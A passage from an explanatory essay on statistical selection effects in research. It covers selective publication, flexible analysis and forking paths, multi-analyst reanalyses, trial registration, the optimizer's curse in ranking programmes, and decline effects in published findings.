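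Pfeiffer, Bertram and Ioannidis (2011), in *Quantifying Selective Reporting and the Proteus Phenomenon for Multiple Datasets*, later estimated the strength of editors' and authors' preferences using 1,167 results on 102 genetic markers in Alzheimer's disease research. Among first studies of a marker, a non-significant result was only 44% as likely to be published as a significant one, compared with 84% among later studies. In the two years after the first study, a non-significant result that leaned the same way as the original was about 73% as likely to be published as one that leaned the other way. Pfeiffer and colleagues had to assume that the same preferences applied to every marker, because most markers had only a handful of studies.

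Some researchers think this kind of selection is useful. De Winter and Happee (2013), in *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective*, simulated a field that publishes a study only if it differs significantly from the average of everything published so far. The findings swung back and forth, but the field needed fewer papers to reach an accurate average than if it had published everything. This argument holds only if the corrections are published. De Winter and Happee also measure efficiency by the number of papers, whereas for a medical treatment the greater harm may be to patients whose doctors acted before the average had settled.

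### Trying several analyses

A researcher with a disappointing dataset can analyse it differently instead of leaving it unpublished. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used a real experiment to show that flexible analysis can support an impossible conclusion. Students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental tune, then gave their dates of birth. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger than the other group (P = 0.040).

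The report was truthful but incomplete. It left out another group of students, who had heard a third song, and ten further questions, including ones about the students' political orientation and the square root of 100. It also did not mention that the team had checked the results after roughly every ten participants and had not decided beforehand when to stop. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the P-value was 0.33.

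Simmons and colleagues then simulated experiments in which the treatment did nothing, starting with 20 people in each group. With a single planned test, 5% of these experiments would give a significant result. Measuring two related outcomes and reporting either one or their average raised the rate to 9.5%. Used alone, adding ten people per group after a nonsignificant first test gave a rate of 7.7%, choosing whether and how to account for gender gave 11.7%, and running three versions of the experiment and choosing whether to drop one gave 12.6%. A researcher who used all four freedoms would get a significant result 60.7% of the time.

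With a higher false-positive rate, fewer studies have to go unpublished to produce a literature full of false positives. If researchers run one planned test per study, Rosenthal's worst case requires 19 unpublished studies for every published one, which is hard to believe for any expensive kind of research. At a false-positive rate of 60.7%, it requires fewer than one.

The 60.7% rate applies to a researcher who tries everything, and it doesn't measure how many researchers do. It also counts results in either direction, so a researcher committed to one prediction would succeed less often. Simmons and colleagues didn't accuse other researchers of fraud, and they included themselves among those who had yielded to the pressure to publish. In about 30 psychology articles, they found cut-offs for a "too slow" response ranging from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Any of these is defensible, and a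 researcher who wants a result will tend to be most convinced by the cut-off that helps produce it.

Flexible analysis also exaggerates effects that are real. Ioannidis measures how much it can do so with the vibration ratio, which is the largest effect a researcher can get from a dataset by varying the analysis, divided by the smallest. In a simulated study of 250 people, the simplest analysis gave an odds ratio of 2.10. Adjusting for one irrelevant variable or another barely changed the result, giving a vibration ratio of 1.01. Excluding the 6% or 10% of people who scored highest on another irrelevant variable gave a ratio of 1.18. Reclassifying five people whose exposure was unclear, either all in favour of the association or all against it, gave 1.55. Combining these choices produced odds ratios from 1.48 (not significant) to 2.88 (significant), a vibration ratio of 1.95.

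The reclassification accounted for most of the change in the estimate, but it assumes that someone who knows how the patients fared settles every doubtful case the same way. More innocent choices changed the estimate much less in this example. Ioannidis also points out that a large vibration ratio inflates published effects only if researchers prefer to report the larger estimates. If they reported every analysis, or picked one at random, published effects would be scattered but not too high on average.

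### One analysis that could have been another

Researchers accused of running many tests and reporting the best often reply, sincerely, that they ran only one. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that this reply misses the problem, because a researcher may run a single test but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently. They think this is far more common than choosing the best result from many tests.

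Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, gives the example of someone who notices a striking pattern among men but not among women, and therefore tests only the men. If the treatment has no effect and the study has equal numbers of men and women, a researcher who tests both groups and reports the better result has an almost 10% chance of finding something significant. A researcher who looks at a graph and tests only the group with the clearer difference has the same chance, despite running only one test.

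Researchers who start with a hypothesis still face forks in the analysis, because one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones. Gelman and Loken use the survey of menstrual cycles and voting from the previous section as an example. The survey reported that ovulation moved single women towards Obama and married women towards Mitt Romney, which fitted the researchers' theory about reproductive goals. Gelman and Loken argue that the theory would have fitted a shift among all women just as well, and that the researchers could have found a suitable explanation even for the opposite pattern.

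Gelman and Loken argue that it is reasonable to criticize researchers for analyses they never ran, though they admit this can seem unfair. A P-value already depends on data that never occurred, because it measures how often a useless treatment would produce a difference at least this large. Anyone who relies on it therefore has to consider how the researcher would have analyzed those other data. In practice, nobody can count the analyses a researcher might have chosen, so the argument gives a reason to distrust a P-value without providing a way to calculate the correct one.

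The distinction affects which remedy works. In 2011, Simmons and colleagues asked authors to disclose every variable, condition and exclusion, which mainly exposes analyses that someone tried or could easily have tried. Their later paper, *False-Positive Citations* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2018), put most emphasis on preregistration, in which researchers write down the analysis before they see the data. This also prevents forking paths, where the data influence the choice of analysis. Gelman, however, doesn't favour confining researchers to a single preregistered comparison.

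Randomly allocating participants doesn't help with unpublished studies or flexible analysis. Gelman (2023), in *A chain as strong as its strongest link*, complains that researchers treat a trial's estimate as unbiased because participants were randomized, even though it is unbiased only if they report all the results. He adds that the winner's curse harms careful researchers more than it harms those who exaggerate, because it is harder to get attention for modest estimates than for inflated ones.

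### A hundred studies, analysed again

When several people analyse the same data independently, their work reveals analyses that a single researcher could have chosen but didn't. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), with several hundred other researchers, took this approach in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. Earlier projects of this kind had often picked questions on which analysts were likely to disagree, whereas this one drew 100 studies from a stratified random sample of articles published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields from economics to psychology. For each study, the organizers chose one claim that the article had supported with a statistically significant result. They gave the article and data to at least five analysts and asked them to test the claim in whatever way they thought best and report a single main result. In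 total, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

To compare the results, the project converted them where possible to Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original effect. Widening this strict tolerance to 0.20, nearly half the median original effect, raised the share only to 57%. Every reanalysis came within 0.05 in just 5 of the 95 studies with a usable original figure.

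The analysts agreed much more often on the conclusion. In 74% of the reanalyses they reached the same conclusion as the original study, in 24% they found no effect or an inconclusive result, and in 2% they found the opposite effect. This suggests that a different choice of analysis in social science seldom reverses a finding but often leaves no clear effect to report.

All the analysts supported the original claim in 34 of 100 studies, and more than half did in 80. If every claim had the same 74% chance of being supported by each reanalysis, only about 22 would have been supported by all five. The disagreement is therefore probably concentrated in some of the claims, while others hold up under almost any reasonable analysis.

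Aczel and colleagues looked for characteristics that might distinguish robust claims from fragile ones. Nearly half of the conclusions from experiments survived every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies. This makes sense because analysts of observational data have more decisions to make about what to adjust for. The analysts' self-rated statistical expertise made no visible difference. Neither did the number of participants, since a larger sample doesn't narrow the choice of analysis.

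The effects also shrank, from a mean of 0.73 in the original articles to 0.49 in the reanalyses. The original authors may have preferred analyses that gave large effects, as the work on flexible analysis would predict. Aczel and colleagues point out that the reanalysts may instead have leaned towards smaller effects, or that both may have happened. Reanalysts, like other scientists, have an incentive to say something new rather than confirm a published result.

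Regression to the mean could also have produced a gap without bias on either side, because only significant claims were eligible for the project. The original researchers would have chosen a reasonable analysis that happened to raise the estimate, so the luck would be in the choice of analysis rather than in the allocation of patients.

The apparent size of the shrinkage also depends on which average is used. The mean fell by a third, but the median fell only from 0.43 to 0.35, or about a fifth. A minority of studies with very large effects must account for much of the difference in means, and converting unusual statistics into Cohen's *d* requires assumptions that may not hold. The fall in the median is probably the better guide to a typical study.

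Reanalyzing the same data does not correct for luck in the original samples. A study with new participants could produce an even smaller estimate of the effect.

The project may also have overstated how robust the literature is. The analysts had read the original article and may have followed its approach, and the project excluded studies whose data it couldn't obtain or whose results it had tried and failed to reproduce with the original method. Some reanalyses may have been worse than the originals, which could have had the opposite effect, but other researchers who reviewed a subset of them found no sign that poor statistical practice explained the disagreement.

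Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration to reduce or remove the gap between original and repeated analyses, because it stops authors from choosing an analysis after seeing the results. They don't expect it to reduce the spread much. A preregistered analysis is still one of several defensible ones, and not necessarily the best.

### Heart trials before and after registration

If registration removes a preference for favourable results, positive findings should become rarer once it is compulsory. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this change in 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements against cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the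 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials had been registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, the public US register, before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

Kaplan and Irvin think that investigators in the earlier trials could measure many outcomes and present the most successful one as the main outcome. As evidence, they note that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the registered one. If investigators had been able to choose the main outcome afterwards, they could have claimed success in almost half of these trials, which is not far from the earlier rate.

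They could also rule out some other explanations. Later trials were no more likely to compare the new treatment with an effective old one, since about 60% used a placebo in both periods. Industry funding was common after 2000, but it should have led to more positive results, not fewer. An increase in publication bias would have had the same effect.

A shift away from easier outcomes doesn't seem to explain the drop in success rates in Kaplan and Irvin's list. Of the 30 early trials, 16 used measures such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which are usually easier to improve than survival, compared with only 4 of the 25 later trials. But the drop is just as steep among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, where 7 of 14 succeeded in the early period and 1 of 21 in the later one.

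Switching outcomes may not explain the whole drop either. Of the 30 early articles, 23 did name a primary outcome. Even if all seven of the others had been successes that the investigators picked afterwards, 10 of the remaining 23 trials would still have been positive, or 43%. (An investigator can of course name an outcome as primary after seeing the results, and an article alone can't show whether that happened.)

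The treatments may also have become less promising. Approvals of new cardiovascular drugs had been falling since about 1998, and the most effective treatments may have been tested first. Ordinary care had also improved, so new drugs had less left to prevent, as may have happened with septic shock. Kaplan and Irvin's sample contains no registered trials from before 2000 and no unregistered ones from after it, so its data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes over time.

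## Choosing the best of many estimates

Even if researchers register every trial in advance, follow their plans and publish every result, a ministry that funds the programme with the highest estimate will, on average, get less than that estimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It is the winner's curse applied to decisions, and it affects any choice of the option with the highest estimated value. It needs no significance threshold, because choosing the highest estimate is itself a form of selection.

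Smith and Winkler had in mind the analyses that companies commission before a large decision, such as how to develop an oil field. They defined an option's true value as the expected value that analysts would calculate with unlimited time and money. A $50,000 consulting study gives only a noisy estimate of that value.

### Three options worth nothing

In their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, a decision maker considers three options whose true values are all zero. The estimates are independent and unbiased, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the decision maker chooses the option with the highest estimate, and that estimate is below zero only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so on average the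 decision maker expects 0.85 from an option worth zero.

The same holds on any scale. If three teaching programmes each truly raise test scores by 4 points, and each evaluation has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the three estimates will be 5.7 points on average.

The overestimate grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly. It is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. For 30 options, *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about 2. (The oil-lease auctions follow the same arithmetic.)

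Options with equal true values are the worst case, because even perfect estimates wouldn't distinguish between them. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values are evenly spaced. Their original averages for this case were too low because of a simulation error, so the table uses the figures from their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

| Gap between neighbouring true values (standard deviations of the estimates) | Average overestimate | Chance of choosing the best option |
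|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of 1, the decision maker picks the best option almost three-quarters of the time but still expects about half a standard deviation too much from the chosen option. The original paper reported an overestimate of only 0.22.

### Why unbiased estimates disappoint

*The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), titotal's blog post about ranking charities, gives an example. Programme A would save 350 lives and programme B would save 400. An evaluator overestimates A by 100 lives and B by 10, so A appears to save 450 and B 410. The evaluator chooses A, which saves 100 fewer lives than expected.

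Now compare that disappointment with the error in the estimate for B, the truly best option. If we replace A's true value with B's, which is higher, the gap between estimate and truth shrinks from 100 to 50. If we then replace A's estimate with B's, which is lower, the gap shrinks again, to 10. Write V for an estimate, μ for a true value, c for the chosen option and b for the truly best one. Then:

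V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The first step holds because no option is truly better than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than c. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates, so the error in V(b) averages zero. The error in the chosen estimate therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if there is any chance that another option's estimate will exceed b's. The argument doesn't require bell curves, independent errors or equally precise estimates.

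Averaging over many decisions doesn't cancel out the errors. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, describes someone who chooses between two options in each of many situations and then averages the expected benefits. For example, a hospital might choose whichever of two treatments has the higher estimated benefit for each group of patients. If the two treatments are equally good in every group, and the estimates are independent and equally precise, the hospital overestimates the chosen treatment's benefit by an average of 0.56 standard deviations in each group, and the average across all the groups is too high by the same amount.

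A single trial can also have this problem if it compares several policies. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2021) point out that the usual estimate for the best-performing policy is biased and its usual confidence interval is unreliable. They construct intervals that account for selecting the best performer.

### When some estimates are noisier than others

In titotal's basic simulation, an evaluator compares 30 programmes. Their true effects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 50. The highest estimate was typically about 25% too high, or 50 lives per million dollars, but the programme with that estimate was in fact the best a little more than half the time.

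The results changed when titotal made half of the programmes speculative, with errors four times as large but true effects drawn from the same distribution. A speculative programme then ranked first in 93% of 10,000 runs, and it was usually the wrong choice. An evaluator who ignored the speculative programmes and chose the top-ranked of the others would have saved nearly twice as many lives. Noisy estimates are as likely to be far too low as far too high, but programmes that are badly underestimated rank too low for anyone to consider.

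If the noise varies enough, an outstanding result can be a worse sign than a merely good result. Denrell and Liu showed this in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (2012), using models in which performance depends on skill and luck.

Suppose the true effects of a set of programmes follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Nine in ten evaluations have a standard error of 1 and the rest have a standard error of 5, but the reader can't tell which are which.

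| Estimate | Chance that it came from a noisy evaluation | Average true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 20% | 1.23 |
| 4 | 55% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 91% | 0.40 |
| 6 | 99% | 0.25 |

An estimate of 3 probably came from one of the better evaluations and a fairly good programme. The better evaluations hardly ever produce an estimate of 5, so a result that high is mostly a sign that the evaluation was noisy. Above 6, the average true effect slowly rises again, but it doesn't match the average for an estimate of 3 until the estimate reaches about 32.

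In Denrell and Liu's other model, each success makes further success more likely. Highly skilled people often succeed anyway, so they gain little from a lucky start. Moderately skilled people gain more, and there are far more of them, so many of the top performers are only moderately skilled. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a search for this pattern among 49,000 Swedish men who had taken a cognitive test for military service. Average ability rose with earnings up to about 600,000 kronor a year (roughly €60,000), then levelled off and dipped slightly at the very top. This fits the models, but family connections could produce a similar plateau, and a cognitive test leaves out much of what makes people good at their jobs.

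### Education programmes in a different order

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a British charity that funds trials in schools, comes close to the ideal of registering and publishing everything. It puts every evaluation report online, and its evaluators normally write their analysis plans in advance. Simpson took the main result of each of the 106 randomized trials the EEF had published by March 2021 and adjusted it for its likely exaggeration, using the method that van Zwet and colleagues had applied to the Cochrane trials.

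The evaluators' assumptions implied a median power of 83%, but Simpson estimated it at 6%. Results that only just reached significance had to shrink by about 60%.

The adjustments also changed the order of some programmes. Butterfly Phonics, a reading programme, had an estimated effect of 0.43 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the Graduate Coaching Program. After adjustment, the figures were 0.19 and 0.30. The Butterfly Phonics estimate was much less precise. The size of the adjustments implies a standard error of about 0.2 for Butterfly Phonics and less than 0.1 for the coaching programme. The coaching programme may not be more effective, but on this evidence it is the better choice.

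Across the whole set, larger estimates tended to come from less precise trials. Publication bias can't explain this, because the EEF had published everything. Simpson attributes it to sensible researchers recruiting more pupils when they expect a small effect. Noise alone would also produce the pattern, since imprecise trials yield more extreme estimates in both directions.

Simpson also estimated that 14% of the 20 significant results, or about three, point in the wrong direction. This estimate is less certain than the others because it assumes that, before the results come in, a programme is as likely to do harm as good. The EEF's results support that assumption, since they are scattered almost evenly around zero. But if school programmes usually help a little, fewer of the significant benefits will be sign errors.

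These results matter for clearinghouses, which collect evaluations and rate programmes so that schools and governments can choose among them. A clearinghouse that ranks programmes by estimated effect will tend to put imprecise evaluations near the top, and schools that adopt the leading programmes should expect smaller benefits than the estimates suggest. Simpson points out that this happens even if policy makers don't pick the programme with the highest estimate, as long as the ranking draws their attention away from those with low or middling estimates.

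A clearinghouse could publish adjusted estimates instead, but it would have to decide which trials to compare each programme with. An effect of 0.43 isn't especially large for a phonics trial, because many of these trials test a narrow group of pupils on skills close to what the programme taught. If Butterfly Phonics were compared with those trials, its estimate might shrink less. Simpson thinks the EEF trials are the right comparison, because an effect size reflects the whole study, including its pupils, its test and what the comparison group was doing. If that is right, ranking programmes by effect size is also misleading whenever their studies differ in these respects, even if the estimates are precise.

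### Changing the assumptions

In March 2026, titotal varied the assumptions of the charity model one at a time. With 30 programmes, increasing the standard deviation of the errors from 50 to 200 lives per million dollars raised the top estimate but reduced the true value of the chosen programme from 181 lives per million dollars to 85. A donor with $100 million could therefore spend up to $53 million on reducing the errors to the lower level and still save as many lives with the rest. titotal doesn't recommend spending half of a real budget this way, but the calculation shows that noise reduces the number of lives saved as well as causing disappointment.

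Being pessimistic about every programme is a poor remedy. With the larger errors, the evaluator would have to underestimate every programme by about 350 lives on average to make the top estimate correct, even though the best programmes actually save only about 200. Nearly all the other estimates would then be much too low.

Dividing the money among the top few programmes doesn't remove the winner's curse either. It made the overestimate smaller but also reduced the number of lives saved, because the second and third estimates are inflated too. In the version with large errors, a programme's true effect averages one fifth of its estimate whatever its rank, so the top three estimates are exaggerated in the same proportion as the top one. Spreading the money did help when one programme, unknown to the evaluator, had errors ten times as large as the rest, but not when the size of the errors varied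 gradually from one programme to the next.

The winner's curse is weaker when all the programmes' estimates share the same errors. If an evaluator overestimates how common malaria is in Uganda, bed nets and vaccines will both look too good there, but their ranking may not change. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen one is too high on average. If the errors are always opposite, the chosen estimate is always too high. If they are always the same, it is too high only half the time and is correct on average.

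Shared errors don't make individual estimates more accurate, and titotal doubts that such errors are common across programmes as different as malaria vaccines and cash transfers. Unlike shared errors, similar true effects make a ranking less useful, because there are few real differences to find.

The curse is also weaker when true effects have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. If a few programmes are vastly better than the rest, the best one may be so far ahead that it still ranks first despite ordinary errors in the estimates. In the simulations with very heavy tails, the top estimates matched the true effects fairly well.

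When errors are heavy-tailed, a more extreme result can be weaker evidence of quality. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms whose performance was the sum of skill, either 0 or 1, and luck, which was drawn once for each firm. In each round, new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth. When luck followed a bell curve, the proportion of skilled firms kept rising. When luck was heavy-tailed, the proportion rose at first, then fell almost to its starting level of 50%, because only extremely lucky firms survived that long. Under their heavy-tailed distribution, a new firm that performs at 1.6 has a 72% chance of being skilled, but one that performs at 10 has only a 55% chance.

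When Denrell and colleagues drew each firm's luck anew in every round, selection worked even with heavy tails. This suggests that a funder with doubts about its leading programmes will learn more from new evaluations than from applying a stricter threshold to the old ones.

### Is the highest estimate still the best choice?

An evaluator who accepts all of this would still be right to choose the highest estimate if the options are comparable and their estimates are equally noisy. A discount based on how good such options usually are would shrink the estimates without changing their order. As Gelman puts it, the curse in this case is that a naive estimate of the value of the optimizer's decisions is too optimistic, not that the decisions are bad.

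Even so, a wrong expectation can lead to a wrong decision when doing nothing is also possible. In the example of the three worthless options, suppose adopting one costs 0.5. The highest estimate exceeds 0.5 about two-thirds of the time, and each time the decision maker adopts a worthless option and loses 0.5.

When some estimates are noisier than others, the choice among the options can itself be wrong, as it usually was in titotal's mixed list. A commenter on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* draws this lesson from Denrell and Liu, and worries that it applies when donors compare cash transfers, whose short-term benefits are fairly well known, with AI safety research, whose value is much less certain.

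The more certain option is not always better. As titotal points out, you can be extremely certain that buying yourself an Xbox will save no lives. The choice depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between options. If the true effects of the speculative programmes had also been four times as spread out, their estimates would have been no more exaggerated, in proportion, than the others, and the best-looking speculative programme would usually have been the right choice. But evaluators never observe the spread of true effects directly, only the spread of the estimates, which combines real differences with errors.

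According to titotal, the charity evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, partly because of such difficulties, and believes that its close scrutiny of programmes already reduces the problem. Scrutiny should reduce the errors, but titotal suspects that a programme that remains much more uncertain than another after equally close scrutiny will still have an unfair advantage in the ranking.

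## What a shrinking effect can mean

Selection makes early estimates too high, which can make an effect appear to shrink in later studies. Estimates also fall when researchers study different people, correct a faulty method or measure something that has really changed. A decline effect is only a pattern in published estimates, so whoever reports one still has to find its cause.

### From card guessing to memory research

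*The Truth Wears Off* (Lehrer, 2010), an article in *The New Yorker*, brought the decline effect to a wide audience. It opened with a 2007 meeting about a newer class of antipsychotic drugs, whose measured advantage over placebo had been falling for years. Investigators suggested several causes, including changes in the patients and in trial design, but none became generally accepted.

According to Scientific American's *The truth we'll doubt*, the psychologist Joseph Banks Rhine coined the term "decline effect" in the 1930s for an apparent drop-off in extrasensory perception. At Duke University, Rhine asked people to guess which of five symbols was on a card. Most got about 20% right, as chance predicts, but Lehrer recounts that a student named Adam Linzmayer averaged nearly 50% in his first sessions. Guessing alone would produce a score that high in fewer than one in 500 runs through the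 25-card deck, so the early sessions may also have had some flaw, such as a way to glimpse the cards.

The psychologist Jonathan Schooler became interested in declines because his best-known finding shrank. In 1990 he and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported that people who described a bank robber they had seen on video were 25% less accurate at recognizing him afterwards. *Decline Effects* (Protzko and Schooler, 2017) recounts that later experiments found smaller effects or none. When more than 30 laboratories repeated the original study, they confirmed the effect but found it smaller.

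Schooler (2014) wrote that this repetition had looked like a "win–win situation", because success would support his memory finding and failure would support the decline effect. But if every disappointing replication counts in favour of the decline effect, the effect can't explain why a particular one disappointed. Yarkoni, in *the ‘decline effect’ doesn’t work that way*, objects that about half of Lehrer's examples don't fit Lehrer's own definition.

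### Four kinds of decline

Protzko and Schooler classify declines by what the true effect was when the first studies took place. The last column of the table shows which result from a large, fully reported new study without design flaws would point to each kind.

| Kind of decline | True effect at the start | What a large, sound new study would find |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | None | No effect, even under the original conditions |
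| Inflated | Real, but smaller than reported | A smaller effect, in line with any large early studies |
| Under-specified | As reported, but only under conditions nobody had identified | The original effect where those conditions hold, and less elsewhere |
| Genuinely decreasing | As reported | A smaller effect under the original conditions, although sound early studies had found the larger one |

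Facilitated communication was a false positive. A trained helper guided a nonspeaking patient's hand over a keyboard, and the patient seemed to type messages. When testers showed them different pictures without telling them, the patient "typed" what the helper had seen. A larger study using the original procedure would have produced the same false result.

*Effect Declines Are Systematic, Strong, and Ubiquitous* (Pietschnig, Siegel and colleagues, 2019) gives the correlation between brain volume and intelligence as an example of an inflated decline. The correlation is real but weaker than researchers first reported.

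An experiment on generosity illustrates the under-specified kind. People playing an online game gave more to a common pot when they had to decide quickly, but the researchers later failed to reproduce their own result. They found that many online participants had by then played many such games, some of them thousands. When the researchers recruited only newcomers, the effect returned.

Opinions can change too. White American students readily attributed negative traits to Black Americans in a 1930s survey, and less readily in repeat surveys from the 1950s to the 1980s. Only part of this decline reflected changed opinions, since researchers in the 1970s found that students had also become more careful about what they admitted.

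Inflated early estimates and a genuine decline in the effect are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because they differ only in how large the effect used to be. A new study, however good, can only measure the effect as it is now. Telling the two apart requires early studies too large and too fully reported for selection to have inflated their results, and new interventions seldom have any.

Whether a decline is under-specified or genuine depends partly on how one describes the effect. If the septic-shock treatment stopped helping because ordinary care had improved, a hospital that still gave the care of the 1990s might reproduce the original benefit. But for a doctor treating a patient today, the benefit has disappeared.

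### Why a decline can be gradual

Schooler suspects that the usual causes may not fully explain declining effects. Regression to the mean explains why a first result is too high, but it predicts a single drop, whereas many published effects keep shrinking for years. He has speculated that observing an effect repeatedly might itself weaken it. His co-author Protzko is sceptical, but they agree that researchers could test the idea by repeating a study several times with the same procedure, sample size, population and analysis, and checking whether the effect still declines.

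A more ordinary explanation starts with replications that are too small because researchers planned them from an inflated estimate. In an example by Pietschnig and colleagues, a first study reports a correlation of 0.30 when the true value is 0.19, so a replicator who trusts it recruits 85 participants instead of the 214 needed. Among replications of that size, the significant results will average 0.29. If journals publish only those, the first round of replications will seem to confirm the original. If later researchers recruit 214 people, the average significant result will fall to 0.21, so the published effect declines in steps even though the true effect has not changed.

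Schooler cites a survey of 44 meta-analyses in ecology and evolution that found effect sizes declined gradually, even after allowing for the larger samples of later studies. Publication delay could explain some of this decline, because researchers take longer to write up and publish null results. The early literature on a topic then contains mostly successes, and the failures are published a year or more later.

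### Four drugs and milder patients

Protzko and Schooler use the glaucoma drug timolol as an example of an under-specified decline, in which later trials enrolled patients with milder disease who had less room to improve. Their source, *The fading of reported effectiveness* (Gehr, Weiss and Porzsolt, 2006), covers 206 randomized trials of four drugs. Timolol and latanoprost lower pressure inside the eye, and pravastatin and atorvastatin lower LDL cholesterol.

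Reported effects shrank for three of the drugs. On the fitted trend, timolol lowered eye pressure by 8.17 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) in 1978 and by 6.25 in 1995. Latanoprost's effect shrank by 1.78 mmHg every five years. Pravastatin reduced cholesterol by about 30% in 1995 and 27% in 2000. Atorvastatin's effect showed no clear trend, but all its trials appeared within about five years, and the data are compatible with a decline as steep as pravastatin's.

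Patients also started out healthier in later trials, and Gehr and colleagues conclude that this was the main cause of the shrinking effects. When the effect is measured as the absolute fall in pressure or cholesterol, they note that starting levels alone explain 48% of the variation in results among timolol trials and 80% among pravastatin trials.

But a factor that explains why trials differ from one another may not explain why their results fell over time. We can use the correlations that Gehr and colleagues report to estimate how much of each decline goes with lower starting levels. Milder patients account for about 60% of the decline for latanoprost and about 46% for timolol.

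Milder patients explain 80% of the decline in pravastatin's absolute effect but none of the decline in its percentage effect. The 80% largely follows from arithmetic, because a drug that lowers everyone's cholesterol by 30% removes 60 points from a patient who starts at 200 and 48 from one who starts at 160. Milder patients therefore show a smaller absolute reduction but the same percentage reduction. Year of publication predicted the percentage reduction better than patients' starting levels did. Something else must have changed, and neither trial size nor whether pravastatin was the new drug or the comparison explains it.

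Gehr and colleagues also measured each effect as the change from before to after treatment among patients who took the drug, without subtracting the change in a control group. Because patients enter such trials after a high reading, part of every measured effect was regression to the mean. If later trials admitted patients with less extreme readings, that part would have shrunk. The figures therefore don't show whether any drug's advantage over placebo declined.

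Trials of two drugs for lowering eye pressure show that comparing results from different periods can be misleading. In 1995 trials, the new drug, latanoprost, lowered eye pressure by 8.25 mmHg, 2 mmHg more than timolol did. But when timolol was new, it had lowered eye pressure by almost as much as latanoprost did in 1995.

### Pilot studies and the larger trials that follow

Researchers usually test a programme to help people stop smoking or drink less in a small pilot study before they run a larger trial. *Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?* (von Klinggraeff, Pfledderer and colleagues, 2024) compared the results of 47 pairs of pilots and larger trials, including some of programmes against violence and sexually transmitted infections. It looked for features that could make a pilot's results look better and that a larger trial might not keep, such as delivery by the researchers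 themselves, extra support for staff or unusually receptive participants.

| Feature that could flatter the pilot | Average fall in effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Absent | 0.24 |
| Present in the pilot, removed in the larger trial | 0.38 |
| Present in both | 0.19 |

The 0.24 shrinkage has causes besides luck and selective reporting, and the further 0.14 has causes besides moving a programme from ideal conditions to ordinary ones.

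The 0.24 is an average over separate calculations, one for each feature. A pair counted as free of a problem in one calculation could have had a different problem, and only 11 of the 69 pairs the search originally found had none. Articles also often omit details such as who delivered a programme. The 0.24 may therefore include some of the loss from ordinary conditions, as well as regression to the mean and selective reporting of pilots. Regression to the mean is likely because a pilot with poor results seldom leads to a larger trial.

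The 0.38 includes all of these, plus any fall in the programme's effect when the feature that made it look larger was removed. That extra fall is uncertain. There are so few pairs that the confidence intervals are wide, and von Klinggraeff and colleagues say that the falls with and without these features were not markedly different.

The effect still fell by 0.19 where the feature stayed in place, so its removal can't be the whole explanation for declines. But the smaller fall is not necessarily good news, because a larger trial in which the researchers again deliver the programme themselves may confirm the pilot's result and still overstate what ordinary staff would achieve. On average, the effect did not fall at all in pairs where the researchers delivered the programme in both trials.

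The most informative figure may be that even in the pairs without a given problem, the larger trials retained only 33% to 49% of the pilot's effect. Separating the causes would take a larger trial that randomly assigned some sites to the pilot's conditions and others to ordinary ones.

### The project that set out to find declines

Protzko and Schooler tried to observe declines from the beginning. With laboratories at Berkeley, Stanford and the University of Virginia, they planned to test newly discovered effects in large samples and repeat each study at every site. Each study would run in two identical blocks, and the team would vary which block it analysed first, because the order should matter if observation itself weakened effects.

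The results appeared in November 2023 with a different emphasis. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) presented the project as a test of rigorous methods, such as large samples and preregistration. According to a news story copied to a mailing list, replicability was 86% for 16 findings, compared with 30% to 70% in some earlier analyses. The Center for Open Science, which promotes such methods and whose executive director was a co-author, announced the paper under the title *The reforms are working*.

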